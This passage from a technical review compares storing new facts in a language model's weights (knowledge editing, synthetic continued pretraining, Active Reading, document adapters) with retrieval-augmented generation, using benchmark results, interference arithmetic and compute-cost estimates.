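Mistral recovered 24% of the benefit of dense retrieval and 16% of the benefit of the right summary. Llama 3 recovered less than 1% of either. Some of the shortfall may come from gaps in the generated questions, because a model can't learn a birthplace from questions that never ask about it. But more questions didn't necessarily help. An older question generator produced over 12 times as many question-answer pairs, but of lower quality, and StableLM2 scored 16.4% after training on them with LoRA, slightly below its starting point.

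### Editing facts directly

Direct editing avoids the coverage problem because each edit specifies the fact to change. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested direct editing with WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 questions and answers. They built the set from changes made to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024, and applied the updates to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

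The editing methods ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT failed within the first few hundred edits. WISE, which stores its changes in separate copies of some weights, lasted longer, but its accuracy fell back to about where it started within 10,000 edits. Ordinary LoRA training worked fairly well for the first 100,000 updates, but then its accuracy fell to its starting level or below. Blending each new LoRA adapter with the earlier ones prevented most of that decline.

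Retrieval was nearly perfect on the original questions, but scored 78.6% on reworded versions and 66.2% on versions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. The retriever searched stored questions and answers, not articles. Finding a stored question and copying its answer is much easier than finding a fact in a long document, so this test overstates retrieval's likely lead in a document-based system. Retrieval helped little on questions that linked two updated facts, because the retriever found both facts only about 10% of the time.

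The editing methods had looked much better in earlier work, partly because the tests were lenient. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that the usual procedure gave the model the correct earlier words of the answer when testing each later word, and cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When models had to write complete answers unaided, the average success rate for single edits on real trivia questions fell from about 96% to 39%. After 1,000 successive edits, it was about 9%.

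In some of those failures, the model had stored the fact but didn't stop after giving the answer. One edited model, when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. In one controlled comparison, ROME's success rate was 95% when the program stopped the output at the right length and 48% when the model had to stop by itself.

Newer editors stay accurate over more updates. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, applied 500,000 WikiBigEdit updates to Llama 3 8B with their method, StableEdit. Accuracy on the edited facts rose from 24.9% to 72.4%, and accuracy on reworded questions reached 66.9%. MEMIT had scored almost zero after 17,000 updates. These results show that a long series of edits need not ruin a model, but they don't show that editing matches retrieval, since Ma and colleagues compared StableEdit with other editors.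 They also acknowledge that token-matching scores may not fully capture whether an edit worked.

Accuracy on supposedly unrelated questions also rose, from 38.9% to 53.8%. The model may have learned the expected form of the answers, which would inflate its score on edited facts too. Or some of these questions may have been about other facts in the set of updates.

### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

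*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish what is missing from a model's weights from what the model has stored but fails to produce.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. In one version the model continued the text, and in the other it answered a question placed at the end. They called a fact "encoded" if the model was right more than half the time in either version. They called it "known" if the model could answer four questions about it without the article's text. Two were in the original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The model answered each question eight times and again had to be right more than half the time.

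The strongest of the 13 models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, these models failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts. With reasoning, they failed to recall 11% or 12%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, rather than storage, is now the main limit on what such models can answer from memory.

The standard for counting a fact as known is stricter than the standard for counting it as encoded, which exaggerates the difference between the two. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four of another set. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test. It would appear to have encoded 99% of the facts but to know only 66%, even though every test was equally hard. Results on the same fact are not independent,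 so the real distortion is smaller, but the comparison still requires tests with matching standards.

Other evidence suggests that models can encode a fact without being able to recall it directly. In models built to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the model hadn't recalled directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts it hadn't encoded. None of the questions required a chain of facts, so reasoning probably helped the models find facts they had already stored. But the encoded facts may also have been easier to guess.

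This result may not fully apply to weight updates. Calderon and colleagues studied facts learned in pretraining, where popular facts appear many times, while an update may include a new fact only once. The share of facts that models fail to encode also varies with size. It was 85% for Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and 23% with 27 billion. Most comparisons of training with retrieval use models towards the small end of that range, so missing facts may account for more of their recall failures.

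### Why a weight update can fail

A model trained on next-word prediction can often learn to predict a particular sequence of words without learning a usable fact. Suppose a page says, "After a recount, the council named Ana Ruiz mayor." A model can learn to predict "Ana Ruiz" from the exact words before it and still fail when someone asks who the mayor is. In the runs by Ovadia and colleagues, the training loss dropped sharply after each epoch, a typical sign of memorized text.

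Paraphrases help because the surrounding words change while the link between the office and the name stays the same. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases for all three models. More paraphrases also meant more training text, which could explain part of the gain. Repeating the original text equally often would show whether it does, but recall collapsed in the Trento study's 100-epoch run, which suggests that repetition alone would not have been enough.

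A fact learned from one sentence may also be hard to use in a different setting. In tests by Yang and colleagues, adding a task instruction before the question cut one editing method's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, while ROME's fell only from 98.5% to 93.0%. The effect seems to depend on how the fact got into the weights. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to the article's wording with more natural versions and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. The facts they tested had probably appeared in many forms during pretraining, so this doesn't rule out a strong effect for facts a model has seen only once.

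Reversing the direction of a question causes a clearer problem. A model trained on "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" has been trained to produce the venue after the band, but not the band after the venue. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, the models did about as well or better in reverse, so they had apparently stored the link in a form they could recognize but not always produce. Retrieval avoids this problem because the retrieved text puts both names in the model's context.

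New facts can also interfere with old ones. Editors such as MEMIT treat a weight matrix as a kind of lookup table. When the model reads the subject's name, the matrix receives an input vector k and returns an output vector that pushes the model towards an answer. The editor calculates the change v that this output needs. In the simplest form, it then adds this matrix to the weights:

Δ = v kᵀ / (kᵀk)

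The output for k changes by exactly v. But the output for another subject, with input vector k′, changes as well:

Δk′ = v × (kᵀk′) / (kᵀk)

The fraction is zero only if the two inputs have nothing in common. Suppose it is 5%, so each edit disturbs an older fact by 5% of the size of a full edit. The disturbances add up to the size of a full edit after about 400 edits if they point in random directions (5% × √400 = 100%), or after 20 if they all point the same way.

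When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches, success on the first batch dropped sharply as they added the others. StableEdit reduces this interference by subtracting the running average of the changes that edits call for, which removes their common direction, and rescaling the rest. In a test of 20,000 edits on Mistral, Ma and colleagues measured 78.9% accuracy with this step. Without it, accuracy was 39.1%, the same as for the unedited model.

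Interference can also weaken a model's ability to use a document it is given. When Soudani and colleagues updated all of StableLM2's weights instead of using LoRA, its closed-book score rose further than with LoRA, to 25.7%. But with the right summary supplied, it scored only 32.5%, compared with 76.1% before training and 82.1% after LoRA training. The training questions came without documents, so the model may have learned to answer without using them.

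The evidence on rare subjects is more mixed. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. In the Trento study, rarer entities also stayed well behind more common ones after training.

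But rare facts aren't always harder to add. For Mistral and Llama 3, Soudani and colleagues found the largest gains from training among the least popular subjects, where the models had the most to learn. Retrieval helped even more with these subjects, partly because its search was more accurate for them. This is probably because fewer other documents mention an obscure person. So part of retrieval's lead on rare subjects comes from easier searches, not poor learning.

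### From a difference in scores to a fault in training

Mousavi and colleagues found that retrieval beat training with the same documents, and they conclude that the limitation lies in the optimization process and not in the documents. The first half of that conclusion is reasonable. If a model fails a question closed-book but answers it correctly when given a document, the document very probably contains the answer and the model can use it. If the model still fails after training on that document, training either didn't store the fact or didn't enable the model to recall it when asked.

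The documents may still be part of the problem, because a model may be able to use a text in its input but learn little from training on it. Ovadia and colleagues' models learned more from paraphrases than from the original chunks, although both contained the same facts. Training also requires the model to store the whole collection in its weights and recall the right fact without seeing the document, whereas retrieval requires it to use only the few documents in its input. The fall in editing success after 1,000 edits shows how much harder it is to store many facts than one.

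The argument also applies only to the questions that retrieval gets right and the trained model gets wrong. A tester can look for the cause by giving the trained model further tests on them:

| Test after training | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the training text from just before the answer | Right | The weights hold the fact, but the question doesn't bring it out |
| Continue the training text from just before the answer | Wrong | Training didn't store the fact |
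| Answer with the gold document supplied | Wrong, though right before training | Training damaged the model's reading |

Training does not always do worse than retrieval. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on multiple-choice questions about events in 2024. Llama 2 7B scored 27.8% before training, 32.9% after continued pretraining, 67.2% with retrieval and 83.2% after training on question-answer pairs. The order was the same for the other two models.

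The winning method had advantages over the others. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same short passages, so the training set may have covered many of the tested facts. The trained model also had a special output layer for choosing an option. The model may have learned how correct options tend to look, while the retrieval reader had only three worked examples. Training on questions about one half of the events and testing on the other half would distinguish these explanations. If accuracy on the unseen events stayed near 83%, most of the gain would have come from learning the quiz format, and if it fell close to 28%, the gain would have come from facts stored in the weights.

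## When trained weights match or beat retrieval

Since 2024, several groups have extended Ovadia and colleagues' use of paraphrases by having a language model restate each document hundreds of times in different forms, then training a model on the results. On some question sets, the best of these models answer from memory about as well as a copy without this training does with retrieval, or slightly better.

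### EntiGraph

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used QuALITY, a set of 265 articles and short books with 4,609 four-option questions. They added the title and author to each question, because a question like "What does the author think?" has no clear answer without the text.

Their method, EntiGraph, first has GPT-4 list the people, places, objects and ideas in a document. GPT-4 then takes pairs and triples from the list and writes a passage about how each group is related in that document. A list of 30 items has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so one short source can produce a lot of varied text. EntiGraph expanded the 1.3 million tokens of QuALITY to 455 million, or 350 for each original token.

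The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on this text for two epochs, mixing in general web text to limit forgetting. Its closed-book accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22%. Training on the original articles alone lowered its accuracy. Simple rewording of the articles helped less than EntiGraph, and its benefit grew more slowly with more text.

Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simplified model in which every fact is a link between two items. Suppose a document links A to B in one sentence and B to C in another. A model that only memorizes will learn those two links but not the link from A to C. EntiGraph picks pairs at random, and if a chain of stated links connects them, it writes out the chain and the missing link. After t passages, the share of links the model knows is roughly:

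share known = p + C × [1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ]

Here p is the share stated in the source, and C is the further share that follows from it. The links fall into groups. Group k has size μₖ, and aₖ is the chance that one new passage states a given link in that group. Links with a high aₖ tend to fill in first, so the curve rises quickly, slows and then levels off. The formula fits the measured accuracy closely, but a sum of this kind can fit most smooth rising curves, so the fit is weak evidence for the explanation.

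Retrieval raised the original Llama model's score by 20.86 points, to 60.35%. Training without retrieval raised it by 16.73 points, about 80% of that gain, as reported in *Continually self-improving AI*, Yang's later dissertation. Adding retrieval to the trained model raised its score to 62.60%.

The retriever's top eight chunks included one from the right article for 99.63% of questions, but that chunk may not contain the evidence, so 60.35% isn't a gold-document ceiling. The study reports gold-document scores only for GPT-4 (86.09%) and GPT-3.5 (72.60%), both given the whole article, so they don't show how high Llama could have scored.

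### Active Reading against the gold document

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, August 2025) did include a gold-document baseline with the same base model. In its method, the model first proposes ways to study a particular document, such as putting its events on a timeline or quizzing itself, then applies each one and trains on the text it has written. In a second version, the model starts by generating questions that might appear on a given test.

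They tested Llama 3.1 8B on FinanceBench and on SimpleWikiQA, the 3,449 SimpleQA questions that have a Wikipedia page as a reference. Each method that generated text produced about 4 billion words.

| Method | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, before training | 7.42 | 3.93 | 6.00 |
| Train on repeated originals | 15.92 | 18.43 | 10.49 |
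| Train on paraphrases | 25.74 | 43.87 | 17.64 |
| Train on question-answer pairs | 47.87 | 44.23 | 17.16 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.33 | 66.18 | 26.83 |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.25 | 61.49 | 25.16 |
| Gold document, same model untrained | 65.85 | 84.71 | 44.36 |
| Gold document, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.55 | 92.49 | 57.43 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that there is still "a substantial gap" between answering from memory and answering with retrieval. That is true on FinanceBench, where the better version recovered 54% of the gold document's benefit across all questions. But on SimpleWikiQA, the trained model matched the score the untrained model got with the gold document.

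But that ceiling was low. The 70B model answered over 90% of the questions from the same documents, so the 8B model's main difficulty was reading them. The 8B model was a base model that had not been tuned to follow instructions, and a tuned model of the same size would probably have read them better.

The researchers infer the gap with retrieval from these gold scores because they had seen reports that modern RAG systems perform close to the gold baseline on both benchmarks. This is doubtful for FinanceBench, where Kobeissi and Langlais's dense retriever found only 34% of the gold pages on average.

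Active Reading trained a stronger model than question-answer pairs did, even though the pairs covered the most answers in a sample of 100 questions. The researchers think Active Reading did better because its text was less repetitive.

Recall from trained weights, like retrieval, gets worse as a collection grows. Accuracy on the original questions fell substantially when 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia documents were added to the training set. Some errors resembled a retriever's near misses. When asked who won a particular award in 2010, one model named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year.

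Raising the learning rate 30-fold and adding much more general pretraining text restored the lost accuracy. But only 5,000 of the 200,000 training steps in the longest of these runs used the documents behind the questions. For the final model, the researchers turned all 6 million Wikipedia articles into a trillion tokens and trained on 8 trillion tokens in total, half of them general text. Its score on the full SimpleQA set rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, while Llama's 405B version scored 17.1%. The new score is still far below the 66% on SimpleWikiQA, although the full set also includes questions without a Wikipedia reference.

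### Synthetic Mixed Training

In *Synthetic Mixed Training* (March 2026), Han, Kim and colleagues reported trained models that beat a strong retrieval system. They first tested the existing methods on QuALITY with up to 700 million synthetic tokens. Training on question-answer pairs alone or on rewritten documents alone brought diminishing gains, and the best result stayed 4.6% below retrieval in relative terms.

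To fix this, they combined the two kinds of text in equal amounts. A small model writes questions about each document, and a larger one, usually Llama 3.1 70B, answers each with a short explanation. The larger model also rewrites the documents by Active Reading. In a refinement called Focal Rewriting, they prompt it to focus each rewrite on one of the generated questions, so that the rewrites cover more topics. The training text also includes 10% ordinary web pages.

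Llama 3.1 8B reached 67.0% on QuALITY with the mixture and 68.2% with Focal Rewriting added. Accuracy was still rising at 700 million tokens.

Han and colleagues suggest that the documents mainly supply facts, while the questions also teach the model how to recall them. To test this, they combined rewritten QuALITY documents with questions about patient records from LongHealth, a medical benchmark. Training on this mix worked better than training on the documents alone, although the medical questions contain nothing about the QuALITY stories. Questions about the stories themselves worked better still, but training on answers without explanations gave poor accuracy. These results fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that models often store facts they can't recall directly.

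For comparison, the untrained model answered with retrieval. Qwen3-Embedding-8B found the 128 closest chunks, and Qwen3-Reranker-8B chose eight of them for the prompt. The Qwen reader in the table is Qwen3 8B.

| Benchmark | Reader | Retrieval, untrained model | Trained model, closed-book | Trained model with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (4,609 questions) | Llama | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
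| QuALITY | Qwen | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth (400 questions) | Llama | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth | Qwen | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench (150 questions) | Llama | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

The trained model beat retrieval in five of the six settings, and its average lead across all six was about 1.6 points. Most of the individual leads are small enough that they could be due to chance. On FinanceBench, Llama led by about 7 questions and Qwen trailed by about 5. If two systems disagree on 30% of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 4.5 points on FinanceBench, 2.7 on LongHealth and 0.8 on QuALITY. On that assumption, only Llama's 2.9-point lead on QuALITY is clearly more than chance.

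The researchers also tried more than one learning rate for each model and reported the best result, which favours training slightly. On QuALITY this probably added well under a point, but Qwen's lead there is only 0.9 points.

Every row compares a trained model with a real retriever, so none of these results shows that a trained model beats the gold-document ceiling. A model given the right passage every time might well have scored higher than the trained one. On LongHealth, adding retrieval to the trained Llama model raised its score from 71.2% to 80.3%, so the documents still contained a lot that it couldn't recall.

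The evidence for combining training with retrieval is stronger. The combination beat retrieval alone in all six settings, by 4.4 points for both readers on QuALITY and by 8.6 and 10.3 on LongHealth. But some of that gain may come from practice at answering questions rather than from learning the facts. The untrained reader had no such practice, and the LongHealth experiment showed that its benefits carry over between subjects.

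Smaller models need far more training text to match retrieval. The researchers trained four sizes of Qwen3 on up to 88 million tokens from QuALITY, then extended the fitted curves to estimate where each model would match retrieval. The 14B model would need 102 times as many tokens as the source, the 8B model 142 times, the 4B model 177 times and the 1.7B model 813 times. All four figures are projections, because the data stop at about 55 times the source. The 1.7B figure is about 15 times the largest amount tested.

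### Methods between the two routes

Some systems store documents in parameters but keep part of the retrieval process. *RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to search its own memory. In each layer, the method copies the block of weights thought to hold most factual knowledge. One copy stays fixed to protect the model's old abilities, the other is trained on the new documents, and a small router chooses between them for each token.

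The model then learns to write out a fragment of about 200 tokens from the document it remembers, and to answer from that fragment. In the last training stage, reinforcement learning rewards it for using this format, reproducing the right fragment and answering correctly. Accuracy with Qwen3-8B was 28.41% without this stage and 35.08% with it.

The test used about 170,000 Chinese news articles from June and July 2025, with English translations. The last two columns show the same base model with retrieval, first with only the top result and then with three results chosen by a reranker.

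| Reader | Language | Ordinary fine-tuning | RING | Top result | Reranked results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | English | 26.92% | 35.08% | 33.83% | 39.51% |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 27.06% | 32.36% | 35.28% | 41.05% |
| Qwen3-14B | English | 28.78% | 41.19% | 31.80% | 38.26% |
| Qwen3-14B | Chinese | 31.83% | 37.92% | 33.26% | 39.82% |

RING beat the reranked pipeline in one of the four settings. The retrieval scores are oddly low, and the 14B model did worse with retrieved text than the 8B model. Without a gold-document test, we can't tell whether the retriever or the reader caused these results. RING's model had also been trained on questions about other articles from the same collection, while the retrieval reader had not.

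Xu and colleagues report that RING is 3 to 19 times faster than retrieval, measured by time to the first token. But RING writes the recalled fragment before the answer. On the 8B model in English, it started after 0.40 seconds, compared with 4.05 for the best retrieval pipeline. At 50 tokens a second, writing the fragment would take another four seconds, eliminating RING's lead.

RING retained earlier facts better than fine-tuning as the researchers added articles in batches. By 100,000 articles, ordinary fine-tuning had fallen from about 27% to about 12%, while RING stayed above 30%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that every update still requires more training, and that the model may distort the text it recalls, which makes its sources harder to check.

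**Document adapters.** Parametric RAG keeps the retriever but gives the model the documents through its weights instead of the prompt. Before any question arrives, the system trains a small LoRA adapter on each passage, using a rewritten version of the passage and some questions about it. When a question comes in, the retriever finds the best passages, and the system adds their adapters to the model's weights.

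Early studies found that adapters beat ordinary RAG, but they scored answers by F1. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows how F1 can mislead. When asked what a singer had fractured, a model with adapters answered "her nose" and scored 1.0. A model given the text gave the same answer but added that the singer had lost some teeth, and scored 0.33.

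They repeated the comparison with a judge model that checked only whether the answer was right. One test used 600 questions about news from 2025 and supplied the gold passages either as adapters, as text or as both:

| Reader | No passages | Adapters | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.50% | 13.50% | 64.16% | 71.16% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.16% | 9.16% | 64.00% | 70.33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.83% | 20.33% | 69.83% | 77.16% |

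For the 7B model, the adapters recovered only 8% of the benefit of having the text. Training used just one rewrite and three questions per passage, so Active Reading's hundreds of restatements might store much more. Even with this light training, adapters and text together beat text alone by about 6 to 7 points. Tang and colleagues conclude that the adapters hold the general sense of a passage but lose its details.

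A third approach, distilled memories, runs the retriever only during training. In *From Lookups to Lessons*, Han, He and colleagues (November 2026) attach ResMem, a separate network of 1.5 billion parameters, to an unchanged Mistral 7B model. For each stretch of Wikipedia text, they record the model's next-token predictions when it is given related passages found by BM25. They then train ResMem to adjust the predictions the model makes without those passages, so that they come closer to the recorded ones. The finished system needs neither an index nor a search.

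ResMem raised Mistral's average F1 on five question sets from 32.83 to 34.48. BM25 retrieval averaged 29.55, below the model's score without documents, so a better retriever would be a more useful comparison. Most of the questions also cover facts that were probably in Mistral's original training data, so the test provides little evidence about new knowledge.

Han and colleagues also counted how many answers changed across all 38,627 questions. ResMem corrected 704 of the original model's wrong answers and made 381 right ones wrong. An earlier distilled memory, which is trained to imitate a retriever without access to the model's own predictions, corrected 633 and made 482 wrong. The net gains are 0.84 and 0.39 percentage points, far less than Active Reading achieved on a much smaller body of text.

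### Dividing data between training and a search index

A developer who trains a model from scratch can also choose how much text to train on and how much to keep for retrieval. In April 2026, Singh, Yu and colleagues studied this choice in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, gave each model search indexes of different sizes, and tested it on nine benchmarks.

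Their main measure was the perplexity of the correct answer, which falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability. They fitted a formula in which retrieval lowers the loss by:

C × (N / 10⁹)^−δ × (D / 10N)^−ζ × ln(1 + ηR / 10⁹)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the index. The other letters are constants fitted to each benchmark. When δ and ζ are positive, as they were on seven of the nine benchmarks, smaller models and models trained on fewer tokens gain more from retrieval. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of a large index adds about the same small amount.

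An index with one token per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain the researchers observed in tests with up to 20 tokens per parameter. Shao and colleagues found that accuracy on trivia questions kept rising as their collection grew to 1.4 trillion tokens. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies covered very different ranges and used different measures. A small random sample of the web rarely contains the answer to a particular trivia question, though it may contain related text that makes the right answer more probable.

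The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about which models gain more. Smaller, less trained models gained more in perplexity, but larger, more trained models gained more in accuracy on most of the multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy is the better measure for a developer who cares about right answers.

Singh and colleagues also built indexes from text that the models had already seen in training. For models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving from these indexes gave 72% to 92% of the gain that came from retrieving new text. Most of retrieval's benefit for these models therefore didn't depend on new information.

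An index's value can be measured as the number of extra training tokens that would have lowered perplexity by the same amount. By this measure, one token in the index was worth more than one extra training token once a model had seen about five training tokens per parameter (95% interval 2.9 to 6.4). Part of the reason is that extra training helps less and less, so retrieval can be the better use of a token even when it adds little. The measure counts only tokens, not the computation needed to search and read the index for every question.

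### Conditions for a fair comparison

Training and retrieval should start from the same documents and the same base model. Synthetic training complicates this, because a 70B model that rewrites the documents for an 8B model also passes on some of its own understanding. To even this out, the retriever can search the rewritten text as well as the originals, or the small model can write its own training text, as in Active Reading. There, the 8B model scored slightly higher after training on its own text (66.25%) than on the 70B model's text (62.26%).

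Both readers should also have the same training in answering questions. Tang and colleagues tested the effect of this training by adding a general adapter, trained on a mixture of questions, to ordinary RAG. With gold passages, the adapter raised Qwen2.5 1.5B from 28.33% to 47.33% on one set of multi-step questions. Combining text with document adapters reached only 40.00%, so training in answering questions could explain all of the combination's apparent benefit on this set. For the 7B model, the general adapter slightly lowered the score on the same questions, and the combination still scored higher.

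Nine runs on the same questions would separate most of these effects. The scores here are invented:

| Reader | No documents | Real retrieval | Gold document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 65 | 75 |
| Trained on questions about unrelated documents | 44 | 69 | 79 |
| Trained on the documents being tested | 68 | 72 | 80 |

With equal practice, retrieval scores 69, one point more than the trained model without retrieval (68). Training appears to win only when that model is compared with the original model using retrieval (65). The gold column shows that even the trained model could gain 12 points from having the right document, but the real retriever adds only 4.

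The tester should use separate questions to choose checkpoints and learning rates, as in the Trento study, and also to choose retrieval settings. The tester should also check the generated training questions against the test questions, because if they match closely, the test would measure memorization of answers instead of learning.

Evaluations should score forgetting separately. Han and colleagues mixed web text into Synthetic Mixed Training to limit forgetting, but they leave a fuller study to later work. The simplest check is to run the original and trained models on unrelated tasks. Some of these tasks should include documents, since training can damage a model's ability to read them as well as its memory, as it did for Llama 2 in Ovadia and colleagues' tests.

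Costs fall at different times. Training costs a lot for each update and little for each question, while retrieval is the other way round. Han and colleagues estimate the computation for training with the formula:

C = 2MD + 6ND

M is the size of the model that writes the text, N the size of the model in training and D the number of synthetic tokens. With a 70B writer, an 8B model and 700 million tokens, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. The paper's estimate of 18.5 hours on one H100 chip assumes that the chip always runs at its peak rate, and it leaves out the work of reading the source documents before each rewrite.

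The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the compute their retrieval pipeline uses. If each chunk has 500 tokens, reranking 128 of them with an 8B model and reading the best eight takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations per question. Training would save compute overall after about 120,000 questions. Without the reranker, which accounts for most of those operations, it would take about 2 million questions.

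Those totals restart from zero whenever the documents change enough to need retraining. Averaged over QuALITY's 265 documents, training costs about 5,000 times as much per document as running a new one through the 8B embedding model to add it to the index. A company that changes its records every day would seldom get enough questions between updates to recover the training cost, but a publisher with a fixed archive and millions of readers might.
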